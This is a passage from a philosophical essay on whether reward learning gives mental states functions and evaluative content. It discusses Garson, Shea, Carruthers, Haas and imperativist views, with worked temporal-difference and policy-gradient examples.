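If lasting longer can give something a function, the theory may attribute functions to too many things. Kingsbury describes rocks of varying hardness on a beach. Waves turn the softer rocks into sand first, and the harder ones last longer because they are hard. But their hardness isn't *for* resisting waves, and a rock that wears away hasn't malfunctioned. Kingsbury calls this process sorting. It isn't selection, because there are no repeated cycles of copying.

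Garson's first answer was that selection takes place within a population, whose members affect one another's chances. Rocks scattered on a beach don't, since each erodes at its own rate regardless of the others. Neander then asked him about rocks in a pile, where the waves rub them together and the harder ones wear down the softer ones.

Garson dealt with the pile of rocks by borrowing a measure called linkage, the proportion of possible pairs in a group whose members affect each other. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, which gives a linkage of 0.4. When several nerve cells compete for a single muscle fiber in a newborn rat, linkage is close to 1, because one cell's success shuts out all the others. A reviewer pointed out that linkage across a whole region of the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, would be about 0.08, far lower than for the rocks.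 Garson replied that the relevant population is only the synapses competing for the same target.

The measure doesn't exclude the rocks, though. Roloff notes that three rocks that all touch one another have a linkage of 1. Peter Schulte imagines a rockfall in which rocks smash into one another as they roll down a mountain, and Brandon Conley imagines them in a tumbler, where any rock can hit any other.

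Garson and Papineau also reply that selection can be cumulative. In zebrafish, a nerve fiber that wins a place in the brain can grow new branches and compete again, while rocks that survive the waves don't go on to develop anything. But Garson and Papineau hesitate to require cumulative selection, because the dark wings that spread among England's peppered moths in the nineteenth century arguably have the function of camouflage, even though a single simple change may have produced them.

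Conley concludes that functions require copying after all. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), Garson replies that requiring copying also admits odd cases. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and one philosopher has imagined a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. Neither crystals nor ball bearings seem to acquire functions this way, so both views need a further restriction.

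Pierrick Bourrat asks why we shouldn't let rocks have uninteresting functions. Garson answers that a definition of function should fit the way biologists use the word, and biologists don't describe rocks as malfunctioning. Bourrat also objects that Garson's notion of a population, whose members must affect one another, is arbitrary. Biologists speak of the wolf population of Idaho without asking whether the wolves interact, and two strains of bacteria can grow at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. Garson replies that an investigator chooses where to draw a boundary on a map, but whether animals affect one another doesn't depend on anyone's choice. Teleosemantics needs this independence because it explains minds by functions, and so can't explain functions by someone's interests. One problem with Garson's reply is that it seems to deny functions to whatever makes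 one strain of bacteria grow faster.

Schulte's own solution is that members of a population must compete. One member competes with another only if it lowers the other's chances *by* doing what raises its own. A fast mouse that reaches a food pellet before a slow mouse is competing with it, but a mouse that falls off a ledge onto another is not. A hard rock gains nothing by grinding a soft one, so the rocks aren't competing. Garson accepts the basic idea but finds the definition too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms others in the course of helping itself, but it isn't competing with them. He also thinks cooperation can bind a population together.

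His revised definition therefore refers to resources. A population is a collection of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects because their use of common resources affects each other's ability to use them. This excludes the tumbler, since its rocks share no resources. It also answers an objection Roloff made before the revision, that birds and crabs hunting the same prey would form a single population. Another of Roloff's objections still seems to have some force. An octopus's neurons survive only if the octopus does, and it competes for food with other octopuses, so it isn't clear why the neurons of different octopuses don't belong to the same population.

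It is also unclear whether reward always produces the competition that the revised definition requires. The red and blue synapses plausibly share a resource, either in the target neuron or in control over the rat's mouth. But reward could strengthen the red synapse without weakening any other, and Garson denies that strengthening without competition creates a new function. A rat that had only ever met red food might then have exactly the same synapse without this kind of function. It would be strange if the synapse's activity could mean "edible" only because it had once outcompeted another synapse. The same question about competition arises for the weights of an artificial network.

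### Conflicting functions and the defense of copying

Harriet Fagerberg objects that the generalized theory produces conflicting functions. Evolution may have given the brain's reward system the function of pursuing food and sex, while learning gives it the function of pursuing a drug instead. A single effect can then be both the performance of a function and a malfunction, in the same sense of "function", which is a more serious problem than one trait having two functions, as a crab's claw may serve for both display and fighting. Fagerberg takes this to show that evolution and learning produce functions of different kinds.

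Garson replies that such conflicts are an interesting consequence of the theory, and no more of a problem than the fact that one person can hold conflicting beliefs. He adds that the traditional theory allows them too, because selection works at several levels. Among water striders, for instance, selection between individual males may favor sexual aggression while selection between groups works against it. This is a fair defense of the theory of function, but conflicts are a bigger problem for a theory of *content*. If a state's content depends on its function, and its functions conflict, the state might be accurate by one standard and inaccurate by the other, with nothing to settle which standard counts.

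Roloff defends Millikan's reproduction requirement by arguing that lasting and reproducing explain different things. Reproduction can spread a trait through a population, but without it, selection can only make the population smaller. Natural selection also favors particular traits, whereas an item that merely lasts keeps nearly all its properties. Its success explains why that individual still exists, but not why one trait became more common than another. Roloff concludes that functions acquired by lasting are at best borderline cases.

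This shows a real difference, but the difference may be an advantage for explaining learning. Garson doubts that natural selection can explain why a particular zebra has stripes, as opposed to why stripes are common among zebras. When we ask why this rat eats red things and ignores blue ones, we are asking about an individual, so the survival of one synapse in its brain is the right sort of answer, even if it is unlike the explanation of stripes.

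### Derived and stabilized functions

Conley and Roloff can still say that the red synapse has a function. On Millikan's theory, it can have a derived function, which comes from the evolved mechanism that produced it, as with the duckling's memory of its mother. Roloff suggests that the brain has an evolved mechanism for strengthening connections that lead to successful behavior, and that each strengthened connection inherits a function from this mechanism. This account doesn't require a population of synapses or competition between them.

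Garson and Papineau themselves use derived functions to explain classical conditioning. A dog that regularly hears a bell before food arrives comes to connect the two, whatever it does in the meantime. The brain doesn't keep the new connection because of any effect the connection has, so the connection wasn't selected over alternatives for doing something useful. It can still represent that food follows the bell, because the conditioning mechanism's function is to produce representations of such regularities. The shocks that changed the sea slug's gill reflex also came whatever the slug did, so that case seems to need a derived function too.

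Garson and Papineau think the two approaches usually assign the same functions when an organism learns from the results of its own actions. The exceptions they have in mind are cases such as addictive drugs, which they describe as setting up a rogue selection process that no evolved mechanism has the function of running. They prefer their own approach because they see no reason to treat evolution as the only original source of functions.

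Shea thinks derived functions are sometimes too vague to determine content. An infant who learns a new face uses a mechanism that plausibly evolved to track individuals by their faces, so the new state has the specific function of tracking that person. But the general ability to associate one thing with another evolved to track *something* useful in whatever patterns turn up. Until the animal uses a new association, its derived function does very little to determine what it represents.

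On Shea's account, learning with feedback can instead give a system a function directly. He calls an outcome a stabilized function of a system if past outcomes of that type systematically help explain why the system still produces it. This can happen through natural selection, through learning, or because the outcome helped keep an individual organism alive. Someone in an experiment who earns money by pressing a key acquires such a function, and we can explain why they keep pressing without knowing why money reinforces behavior.

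Shea can exclude the rocks without defining a population, because erosion isn't on his list of processes that count. Garson's theory is more unified, but Shea thinks the processes on his list tend to go together in nature. To ground content, an outcome must also be robust, meaning the system produces it in response to different inputs and in a range of relevant conditions. A rat with a single synapse that responds only to red might not qualify.

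Shea's account also handles punishment better. A rat in a water maze learns to swim to a hidden platform because failing to reach it is unpleasant. Shea explicitly allows that a behavior can be stabilized by the bad results of not performing it, so the octopus's retreat could acquire a function partly from the pain of attacking. He still identifies the function with an outcome, such as reaching the platform, and not with representing the alternative as bad.

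The choice between these accounts matters most when a reward doesn't benefit the animal, as with saccharin. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever at the sound of a tone because pressing brings water sweetened with saccharin. On the generalized theory, the connection between tone and pressing was selected because pressing brought something sweet. Shea's account gives pressing a similar function, since sweetness stabilized it. Pressing therefore succeeds whenever the sweet water arrives, and a state that means "sweet water available" is then accurate.

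A defender of derived functions can find a mistake here. If the learning mechanism evolved to produce behavior that nourishes the rat, the new connection may derive that function from it, in which case the connection's activity means "nourishment available" and is false every time. (Alternatively, the mechanism has malfunctioned and the connection has no derived function.) This error concerns the rat's interests, but it depends on a standard that comes from evolution, and "nourishment available" still isn't evaluative.

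This is a difficulty for the view that reward learning by itself can produce evaluative content. When learning alone gives a state its function, the standard of success is whatever reinforced the behavior, and the state can meet that standard perfectly while the rat starves. The state could be wrong about value only if its function were to match how good an outcome is, and the accounts of learned function don't show that reward gives any state that function.

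## The view that learned states represent value

Value estimates are the best candidates for learned states with evaluative content. A learner corrects them until they match the total future reward, whereas no process adjusts the red synapse to match how much good the food will do. Value estimates also come in degrees, cover both gains and losses, and can be too high or too low. Several philosophers think states of roughly this kind represent how good or bad things are for the creature that has them.

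### The temporal difference rule

The temporal difference rule updates an estimate each time the learner passes from one situation to the next:

error = reward + discount × next value − current value

new value = old value + rate × error

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The rate, also between 0 and 1, is the share of the error that the learner corrects in each update.

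Suppose a rat sees a light, hears a tone, and then gets an unavoidable shock, which counts as a reward of −1. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and all values start at 0. On each trial, the rat's brain updates the light's value when the tone begins and the tone's value when the shock arrives.

| Trial | Light's error | Light's new value | Tone's error | Tone's new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
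| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.45 | −0.225 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.25 | −0.875 |
| Limit | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the light's value doesn't change, because the light leads only to a tone that is still worth 0. By the second trial the tone is worth −0.5, so the light's error is 0.9 × −0.5, or −0.45, and half of that is added to the light's value. The light acquires negative value even though no shock ever follows it directly. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, gives a positive example in which grinding coffee beans isn't rewarding but has value because it leads to a cup of coffee.

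These values can be wrong. Suppose the experimenter disconnects the shock generator after long training. The tone's value is still −1 and the light's is still −0.9, but both should now be 0 because no shock will follow. On the next trial, the missing shock produces an error of +1, and the tone's value rises to −0.5. The light's error on that trial is 0.9 × −1 − (−0.9), which is 0. The light's value is wrong, but it is consistent with the tone's old value, so the rule doesn't change it until the following trial.

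An accurate estimate can also produce errors. If the shock comes on a random half of trials, a value of −0.5 for the tone is exactly right, yet every trial produces an error, and a single shock moves the estimate to −0.75. An estimate's accuracy therefore depends on the average future outcome, and the error on any one trial is only a rough measure of that accuracy.

### Shea on prediction errors

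Brains seem to use something like this rule. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys that received squirts of juice. An unexpected squirt made the neurons fire faster. When a familiar signal came about a second before the juice, the neurons responded to the signal and not to the juice, and their firing dropped if the juice failed to arrive. *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons* explains that the response to a cue is proportional to the value of the reward expected after it. The neurons' activity matches the error in the formula much better than it matches reward.

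Shea argues that these error signals represent the contents of other representations. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post named after Shea's paper, quotes the main steps of the argument. By Shea's criterion, a signal represents another representation's content if the signal's own correctness depends on that content. It isn't enough for the signal to concern the representation in some way. A remark that a price tag came from a dot-matrix printer is about the tag but not the price on it, whereas "That's less than it was last week" is about the price.

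Prediction errors meet this criterion. According to Shea, they represent that the animal's estimate of the average reward for an action differs from the current feedback by a certain amount. They also have directive content, which is to revise the estimate up or down in proportion to that difference. Having such content requires no concepts, only conditions under which the signal is correct or obeyed.

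Shea's wording matters in the case of the disconnected generator. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes the error as indicating the *inaccuracy* of an estimate of expected reward. On that description, the light's error of 0 is wrong, because the light's value is off by 0.9. The 0 is correct if the error represents a difference from current feedback and that feedback includes the tone's value.

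The argument gives good reason to treat value estimates as representations, because it is hard to see how an error signal could be about their content if they had none. But it doesn't show that this content is evaluative. An estimate of "the reward this action brings on average" looks like a forecast, and a positive error means that the forecast was too low, not that something good happened. For example, a mild shock produces a positive error if the estimate predicted a stronger one. According to the blog post, it is clearer what prediction errors represent than how the expectations they correct are structured.

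### Carruthers on valence

Carruthers argues directly that valence represents adaptive value, the contribution that a thing or event makes to biological fitness. Valence responds to primary rewards and punishers, which mattered to the survival and breeding of the animal's ancestors, and to whatever predicts them. It therefore carries information about adaptive value, which is why it is useful for choosing between options and correcting stored values. Carruthers applies Shea's theory of content, on which a state represents a condition if tracking that condition explains why the state has come to play a stable role.

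Learning extends this system to new objects. When someone gets ill after eating a chicken salad and is then disgusted by chicken, their disgust represents chicken as bad for them. If a virus made them ill instead, the disgust is false, and its falsity doesn't depend on the chicken's color, smell or taste. Natural selection strongly influenced what disgust represents, but only this person's history explains why they represent chicken falsely.

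Carruthers denies that valence represents goodness "as such", but valence could still have the content an evaluativist needs. Carruthers compares it to the representation of approximate number. Many animals can tell that one group of dots is larger than another without having concepts of number or of more and less, yet they still represent how many dots there are. In the same way, a rat could represent how bad a shock is without any concept of badness. This answers the worry that evaluative content is too sophisticated for rats. Whether a particular brain signal tracks badness, or just something that usually accompanies it, is a separate problem.

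Valence needn't be conscious either. *Pleasure and Desire* (2025), a blog post that draws on Carruthers's later work, gives the example of reward signals that the gut sends to the brain after an animal eats sugar or fat. These signals presumably help the brain distinguish sugar from saccharin, since they can respond to what the food contains after the taste has gone. They make reward correspond more closely to benefit, though an animal can still come to prefer something that does it no good.

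Martínez and Barlassina make the sharpest criticism of Carruthers in *The informational profile of valence*. They hold that pleasant and unpleasant states are commands to get more or less of something, and argue that these states carry too little information about the world to describe or evaluate it. They cite a 1976 experiment by Mower in which people rated how pleasant various temperatures felt. A cold stimulus was pleasant when the person's body was too warm and unpleasant when their body was too cold, so the ratings revealed almost nothing about the temperature of the stimulus or the body separately. An evaluativist can say that the pleasure represents the combination of the two temperatures as good. Martínez and Barlassina reply that this content would be an odd disjunction, "warm outside and cold inside, or cold outside and warm inside", and that cognitive science should avoid explanations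 that appeal to such disjunctions.

But the combinations do have something in common, since each brings the body back toward its normal temperature. This is a legitimate biological property, and roughly the one an evaluativist would expect the pleasure to represent. What is good for an animal depends on its condition as well as its surroundings, so a signal of what is good for it has to reflect both.

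Martínez and Barlassina make a stronger case about the word "value". Carruthers points out that neuroscientists describe the relevant brain activity as coding the values of outcomes. As Martínez and Barlassina note, an apple in the neuroscientists' models might be worth +5 to someone hungry and a glass of water +1, and these numbers indicate which one the person will choose. Philosophers disagree about whether preferring something involves representing it as good, and these numbers don't settle that.

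### Schroeder and Haas on what reward does

Schroeder's theory of desire gives reward an even larger role. As Tan presents it in *Can machines have desires?*, the theory holds that to desire something is to constitute it as a reward. For Schroeder, something is a reward for a creature because representing it as obtained produces a learning signal. He regards people's tendency to repeat rewarded behavior and their enjoyment of rewards as common effects of reward.

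Tan's evidence that reward doesn't require pleasure includes a study of hospitalized heroin users, who pressed a lever three thousand times in 45 minutes to get 3.75 milligrams of morphine, although they rated that dose as worthless. They wouldn't do the same for salt water. In another study, rats ate eagerly when experimenters stimulated their hypothalamus, but without the tongue movements and paw licking that normally accompany tasty food. For the learning signal, Tan cites an experiment by Bao, Chan and Merzenich, who played rats a tone and then stimulated the midbrain regions that release dopamine. The rats' auditory cortex reorganized to process the tone's frequency better, but blocking dopamine receptors there prevented the change.

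This experiment shows that dopamine can cause learning without any outside reward. It doesn't show that the rats came to represent the tone as good, since they could come to hear it better without doing so. Schroeder's theory has the same limitation as Dretske's account of desire, on which a rat can want sweetness without representing it as good. Whether something is a reward depends on how the brain *uses* a representation, not on the representation's content. Schroeder's theory may well be right about desire, but it supports evaluative content only if we add that, by treating something as a reward, the brain represents it as good.

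Haas comes closer to making this addition, arguing that minds represent not only what states of affairs are but also how good or bad they are relative to one another. The process, which Haas calls valuation, attributes reward and value to everything from objects to moods. It happens below the level of conscious judgment and varies with the creature's goals and circumstances. For example, coffee is valuable in the morning to someone who wants to work, but not at night to someone who wants to sleep. Haas argues that the function of valuation is to select what to look at, remember and do.

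Haas's most striking example is binocular rivalry. When experimenters show a different picture to each eye, people see the two pictures alternately. They tend to see a picture first or for longer if it has been paired with reward, but if a picture has been paired with punishment, they tend to see the other one. A picture that predicts punishment is just as informative as one that predicts reward, so this suggests that the visual system responds to whether a picture predicts something good or bad, and not only to how informative it is.

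A second line of evidence concerns how well people remember to do things later. They do better when money depends on it, and people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the reward system, tend to do worse. Haas presents findings like these as inductive support, comparing them to sightings of white swans, and does not claim that *all* selection in the mind depends on valuation.

This is good evidence that estimates of reward influence much of mental life, but it is less clear that they represent things as better or worse. Haas defines value in the usual way, as expected future reward, and the step from "more reward to come" to "better" still needs an argument.

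### The objection that value estimates only predict reward

Haas also uses an example from the computer scientist Richard Sutton that illustrates the gap. A weather forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday, giving a 90 percent chance on Monday and a 60 percent chance on Tuesday. A forecaster who uses the temporal difference method immediately lowers the Monday forecast for similar weeks, without waiting for Saturday. The forecast changes in the same way as the light's value did in response to the tone's, but it doesn't represent rain as good or bad.

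The rule therefore doesn't make the predicted quantity a value. The tone's estimate of −1 is accurate if a punishment signal of that size is coming. That is a fact about what will happen in the rat's brain, and "a punishment signal is coming" seems as descriptive as "rain is coming". The estimate also depends on what the rat will do. Once the rat learns to escape after the tone, it should expect very little punishment when it sees the light, although the shock would be just as bad for it as before.

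Some of this objection's force comes from the phrase "plain fact", but a state that represents a plain fact can still have evaluative content. If Cutter and Tye are right that an injury's badness is a biological fact, a state can represent the injury as bad by representing that fact. The objection therefore succeeds only if expected reward is not the kind of fact that value consists in.

Defenders could say that reward is the right standard because it is the creature's own. Haas treats reward as subjective because coffee, say, rewards some people and not others. If what is good for a creature is whatever its reward system rewards, then predicting reward is the same as predicting what is good for the creature. This view would make evaluative content easy to get, but it would rule out most of the mistakes we wanted such content to allow for. For example, a rat that fills up on saccharin would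 be right to rate it highly.

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, raises a related problem about "wireheading", or stimulating one's own reward system. If the signal is what matters, the best life is one spent pressing a button that maximizes it. Most people regard this as a disorder, and they can resist milder versions of it, such as compulsive scrolling, when they think about it. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, also argues that neither expected value nor reward by itself can be identified with what an agent values. Where reward gets its authority, if it has any, is a question that the case of pain makes more pressing.

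Another reply is that value is a common currency. A value estimate already puts food, pain and effort on one scale, but forecasts of rain and wind can't be weighed against each other without knowing how much each matters. Haas's *Reinforcement learning* describes how researchers measure this by offering people a choice between a smaller payment for an easy task and a larger payment for a hard one. They work out from the choices how much money makes up for the extra effort, then look for brain activity that matches these amounts. These researchers think that the brain actually assigns values, whereas earlier economists assumed only that people choose *as if* they were maximizing some value.

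A common scale isn't enough to make learned states represent value, though. Price tags put apples and umbrellas on one scale, but they represent only what the shop charges. Likewise, a brain could convert food and shocks into predicted amounts of reward signal without representing how much good or harm the food and shocks do.

### What choosing adds

The common currency matters more when a system uses it to choose. Suppose a rat's brain compares its estimates for food, water and rest and selects the option with the highest estimate. On Papineau's account, the estimates represent the condition under which this choice achieves its purpose. If the purpose is to benefit the rat, choosing water over food succeeds when water would do the rat more good.

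This improves on the red synapse, whose activity could mean "edible" without referring to value. "Edible" doesn't explain why the rat was right to choose water, "wet" doesn't explain why it was right to choose food an hour later, and "harmless" doesn't explain why a starving rat does well to cross an electrified floor. In each successful choice, the rat took the better option. The overfed rat should give one more pellet a low value, and if it gives it a high one, the estimate is wrong even though the pellet is edible.

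Successful choices may all bring more reward signal too, so the reply works only if the choosing mechanism's purpose is to bring benefit rather than reward. Evolution plausibly gave it that purpose, since animals that chose well left more offspring. If learning alone set the purpose, the mechanism would succeed whenever it brought more of what had reinforced the rat's choices, including saccharin. So the argument supports the view that evolution provides a scale of good and bad, and learning determines where things like lights, tones and chicken salads fall on it.

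De Font-Reaulx makes room for this possibility by comparing reward to the signals the retina sends to the brain. Those signals change how far away a tree looks to a person, but the person perceives the tree's distance, not the signals. Reward signals could likewise be *evidence* about what de Font-Reaulx calls basic value, the quantity that value estimates are about. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, without any new reward or punishment. Wireheading would then produce misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that one has built for oneself.

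As the comparison shows, reward signals can correct an estimate without the estimate being about them, so the objection's inference is mistaken. De Font-Reaulx also notes that temporal difference learning can still reach the correct basic values if the signals are right on average. If the signals are systematically misleading, as when sweetness stands in for healthy food, the learner may never reach those values. This could be true of a rat that overrates saccharin.

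However, de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. On this definition, an imaginary man called Kurt might pursue holiness all his life even if nothing in the world is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes such estimates of value accurate as a further question. An evaluativist has to answer it, and the natural answer, which Carruthers and the consumer theory give, is that the estimates are accurate when they match adaptive value or benefit.

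### Applying the three tests

We can apply the accuracy test to the rat by separating punishment from harm in two ways. The experimenter could numb the rat's feet but leave the current strong enough to burn them. An estimate of −1 for the tone would then be wrong as a forecast of punishment but would correctly represent the harm. Or the experimenter could lower the current so that it stings as much as before but does no damage. The same estimate would then correctly forecast the punishment but exaggerate the harm.

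The estimate passes the test only if its content concerns harm, and the best reason to think it does comes from the evolved function of the system that uses it. But adaptive value isn't quite the same as what is good *for the creature*. Mating that kills a male spider can have high adaptive value and still be very bad for him. An evaluativist could appeal to a narrower function, such as keeping the animal's body in working order, but would have to show that value estimates have that function.

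The scale test is much easier. Suppose crossing the electrified floor gives a rat a reward of −1 now, and the food on the other side gives a reward one step later of 1.5 if the rat is starving and 0.5 if it is slightly hungry. With the same discount of 0.9, the value of crossing is −1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.35 for the starving rat and −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.55 for the slightly hungry one. If staying put has a value of 0, only the starving rat should cross. Value estimates allow this comparison whether they represent benefit or only predict reward.

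Whether a value estimate passes the motivation test depends on what the rest of the brain does. In the example of the light and the tone, the rat could learn every value in the table while restrained, and Schultz's monkeys didn't have to do anything to get their juice. A value estimate affects what an animal does only if some other mechanism uses it. When one does, a change in the estimate can immediately change the animal's choice, without further training of the movement. This is an advantage over Dretske's bird, whose inner state influenced pecking through a connection that earlier rewards had fixed. If the mechanism evolved to use value estimates because they track benefit, their content also helps explain why they have this influence.

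But an animal's behavior may not depend on its value estimates. If the urge to flee is separate from valence, as Carruthers holds, a rat might jump the barrier because of the urge alone, even if it also represents the shock as bad. A learner can also improve its policy without consulting value estimates when it acts, although Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, deny that the standard methods for doing this are free of value.

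## The view that learned states direct action without representing value

Reward could improve an animal's behavior without leaving any state that represents how good something is. Learning might produce only tendencies and urges of various strengths, and any content these had would be directive. Computer scientists have built learners that work roughly this way, and some philosophers argue that even pain and pleasure are commands rather than evaluations.

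### Learning a preference between two actions

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B. It stores a number for each, called a preference, and a formula turns the preferences into probabilities:

probability of A = exp(preference for A) / [exp(preference for A) + exp(preference for B)]

After each choice, the learner updates both preferences:

chosen action: new preference = old preference + rate × reward × (1 − its probability)

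other action: new preference = old preference − rate × reward × its probability

Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The learner, which has a learning rate of 1, picks A and gets a reward of 1. Its preference for A rises to 0.5 and its preference for B falls to −0.5, which makes the probability of A 0.731. If it picks A again and gets the same reward, the preferences move by a further 0.269, to 0.769 and −0.769, and the probability of A becomes 0.823. This is a simple case of policy gradient learning, which changes a policy in the direction that would increase reward.

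The preferences respond to reward, as value estimates do, but they don't estimate it. The preference for B fell even though the learner had never tried B, and it would have fallen just as far if B's reward had been 100. The preference for A passes 1 after the fourth rewarded choice and keeps growing, although A's reward never exceeds 1. An estimate of A's value would approach 1 and stay there. Adding 50 to both preferences wouldn't change the learner's behavior, but adding 50 to two accurate value estimates would make both badly wrong.

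On this view, a learned preference is an instruction, so no amount of reward would make a preference of 0.769 correct. A preference for A can still be bad if B would have yielded more reward, but that doesn't make it false.

It is simpler to treat a policy learner's preferences as instructions than as comparisons, such as "A is better than B", which can be false. In an example from Hayden and Niv (2021), *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy learner may end up always choosing the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, which can be treated as the instruction "choose the third action". As comparisons, these weights would misrepresent the third action as better than the fourth and the first as equal to the second, even though the learner is getting as much juice as it can.

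Papineau's recipe might still give the preference for A descriptive content, namely whatever condition makes A succeed. But as with the red synapse, that content wouldn't include how good the result is.

### Whether policy learning avoids value

Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, propose policy gradient learning as a minimal model of operant behavior, behavior shaped by its consequences. In most neuroscience models, animals learn a value for each action and then compare the values. Bennett and colleagues argue that policy gradient models explain several behavioral and neural findings more simply because they omit value learning.

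Fox and Loewenstein reply that these models omit value from acting but not from learning. In the example of A and B, a single reward follows each choice, so the learner can update on that reward alone. But this doesn't work for the rat in the two-compartment box. Jumping takes effort immediately and the shock comes later, so a rat that updated only on immediate reward would learn to stay.

REINFORCE, a common policy gradient method, solves this problem by using the return, the discounted total of the rewards that follow an action. If the reward is −1 for jumping and −10 for the shock that comes one step after staying, and the discount is 0.9, the return is −1 for jumping and −9 for staying, so the rat learns to jump. The return is a sample of the quantity that a value estimate is meant to predict, so Fox and Loewenstein conclude that the learner does represent value. They call the representation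 "volatile" because the learner doesn't keep it from one episode to the next or use it to choose actions.

This is a good objection to the phrase "value-free", but a weaker one to the claim that reward leaves only directive states behind. The return is a total of rewards already received, and only the altered tendencies remain afterward. Some policy gradient methods don't compute a return. Instead, each action leaves a fading trace, and each new reward strengthens past actions in proportion to their remaining traces. Fox and Loewenstein point out that one can still derive value mathematically in such a system. That seems too weak a reason to say that the learner represents value, since one can derive many quantities from a brain that the brain never uses.

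The actor-critic method is a mixed case. Its critic estimates the total future reward from each situation, and its actor uses the critic's prediction errors to adjust preferences for actions. An animal that learned this way would have lasting value estimates for situations, such as hearing the tone before a shock, but none for individual actions. It could choose without comparing values and still have states that are candidates for evaluative content.

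### Evidence from brains and choices

Hayden and Niv criticize the idea that the brain assigns each good an amount of worth on a common scale and then compares the amounts. They distinguish this kind of worth from the total future reward that value estimates predict, so their argument doesn't directly count against such estimates. They accept that people can work out values when they need to, but deny that brains usually choose this way. Someone choosing between an orange and a car, for example, can take the orange if they are very thirsty, or the car if they have to get somewhere, without calculating the worth of either.

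The main evidence for stored values comes from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just behind the eyes, whose firing correlates with the value of the options offered. But in an early study by Tremblay and Schultz, these neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. This looks more like a preference between the options than a record of each option's value. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that other studies found responses that varied less with the alternative, but argue that the firing might reflect the identity of the option or the attention it attracts.

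They suggest a stricter test. If the neurons represent amounts of value, two offers of 0.05 milliliters of juice should together produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10 milliliters. In 2021 they knew of no experiment that had tested this.

The most interesting behavioral evidence for this view is an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. They then had to choose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second. They tended to choose the one from the second pair, even though it never brought a reward and the other sometimes did. A policy learner would make this mistake because it had learned to choose that option and reject the other.

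Hayden and Niv think value learning can't explain this result, but that claim seems too strong. People may have learned how good each option was relative to its partner and then wrongly compared these relative values across pairs. In that case a false evaluation would explain their choice. The experiment is good evidence that learning depends on the alternatives, but it doesn't show that people learned something purely directive.

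In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington and colleagues (2023) studied nine mice learning to collect a reward that came some time after a cue. A REINFORCE-type model fit the mice's behavior better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters. This supports direct policy learning in one simple task, though a different value-learning model might have fit better.

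### Feelings as commands

An animal's feelings might be evaluations even if its habits are only tendencies to act, but on the philosopher Jesse Prinz's theory, the valence of an emotion needn't represent anything as good or bad. Each emotion contains a valence marker, an inner reinforcer with a content like "more of this" or "less of this". In fear, one part of the emotion represents danger, and the marker discourages whatever brought the fear on. Valence then does for the creature roughly what reward does for a policy learner.

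Imperativists differ on what the "this" refers to. Suppose someone's hand is under scalding water. Martínez (2021) holds in *Imperative Transparency* that the pain is unpleasant because it commands the person to deal with the damage to the hand. According to Martínez, Colin Klein thinks the unpleasantness is a command not to have some *other* mental state, though Carruthers reads Klein as having no theory of pain's badness. Barlassina and Hayward (2019) argue in *More of me! Less of me!* that the command concerns the experience it is part of, so an unpleasant pain has the content "less of me!".

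Barlassina and Hayward connect their version to learning. They imagine a creature with an injured ankle and no inborn instructions for treating it. Walking normally produces an unpleasant experience, so the creature tries other gaits and adopts the one that hurts least. Later it finds that ice and a certain sleeping position also help. The experience's command, "Less of me!", doesn't specify any of these actions, so the creature has to learn which ones satisfy it.

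Martínez objects that a state whose function is to get rid of itself would be like Marvin Minsky's "ultimate machine", which only switches itself off. Ending a pain helped our ancestors survive only when it protected their bodies, so the pain's evolved function should concern the body. This is plausible, but it makes painkillers harder to explain, since they stop the command without repairing anything. Martínez compares some pains to spam, which is reasonable to block when its requests are insistent or impossible to fulfill.

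Barlassina and Hayward point out that people often try to get rid of a pain before they know whether they can do anything about the injury. Martínez attributes this to a general tendency to avoid distressing experiences. People with a spider phobia, for example, spend less time looking at pictures of spiders, but nobody thinks that the sight of a spider is a command to stop seeing it.

Martínez and Barlassina also give an imperativist account of learned expectations. Someone expects great pleasure from a carambola fruit, finds it disappointing, and is less eager for the next one. On their account, learning has weakened a command rather than corrected an evaluation of the fruit. But if learning adjusts the command's strength to match the experience of eating the fruit, the command can be too strong or too weak. The learned state then looks like a forecast as well as a command, even if it forecasts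 only the strength of a future command.

They also propose a way to tell the two kinds of content apart. A state is directive if it carries more information about the creature's behavior than about the world, and descriptive if the reverse is true. The preferences for A and B are clearly directive by this standard, since they fix the probability of each action and carry no information about what reward B would bring. But the value a restrained rat learns for a tone that precedes an unavoidable shock is descriptive. The rat can't do anything about the shock, so the value carries more information about what is coming than about what the rat will do.

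### Trade-offs and reasons

Evaluativists point to how animals weigh different kinds of goods, such as food against safety. Carruthers argues that value alone can explain both learning and choice, so commands are unnecessary. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, replies that someone choosing between pizza and pasta can imagine eating each and compare the strengths of the resulting commands. Carruthers concedes that neither account has a strong advantage in explaining how such competition between options leads to action.

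Policy learning has more difficulty with new combinations of options. A preference of 0.769 for A comes from choices between A and B, so it isn't a reliable guide to choosing between A and an action from another task. People in Palminteri's experiment made the mistake of relying on such preferences in new pairings. An animal that reliably chose well between options it had never encountered together would need some measure of each that didn't depend on the original alternatives. Devaluation experiments, which make a familiar outcome less attractive after training, help to show whether animals have such a measure.

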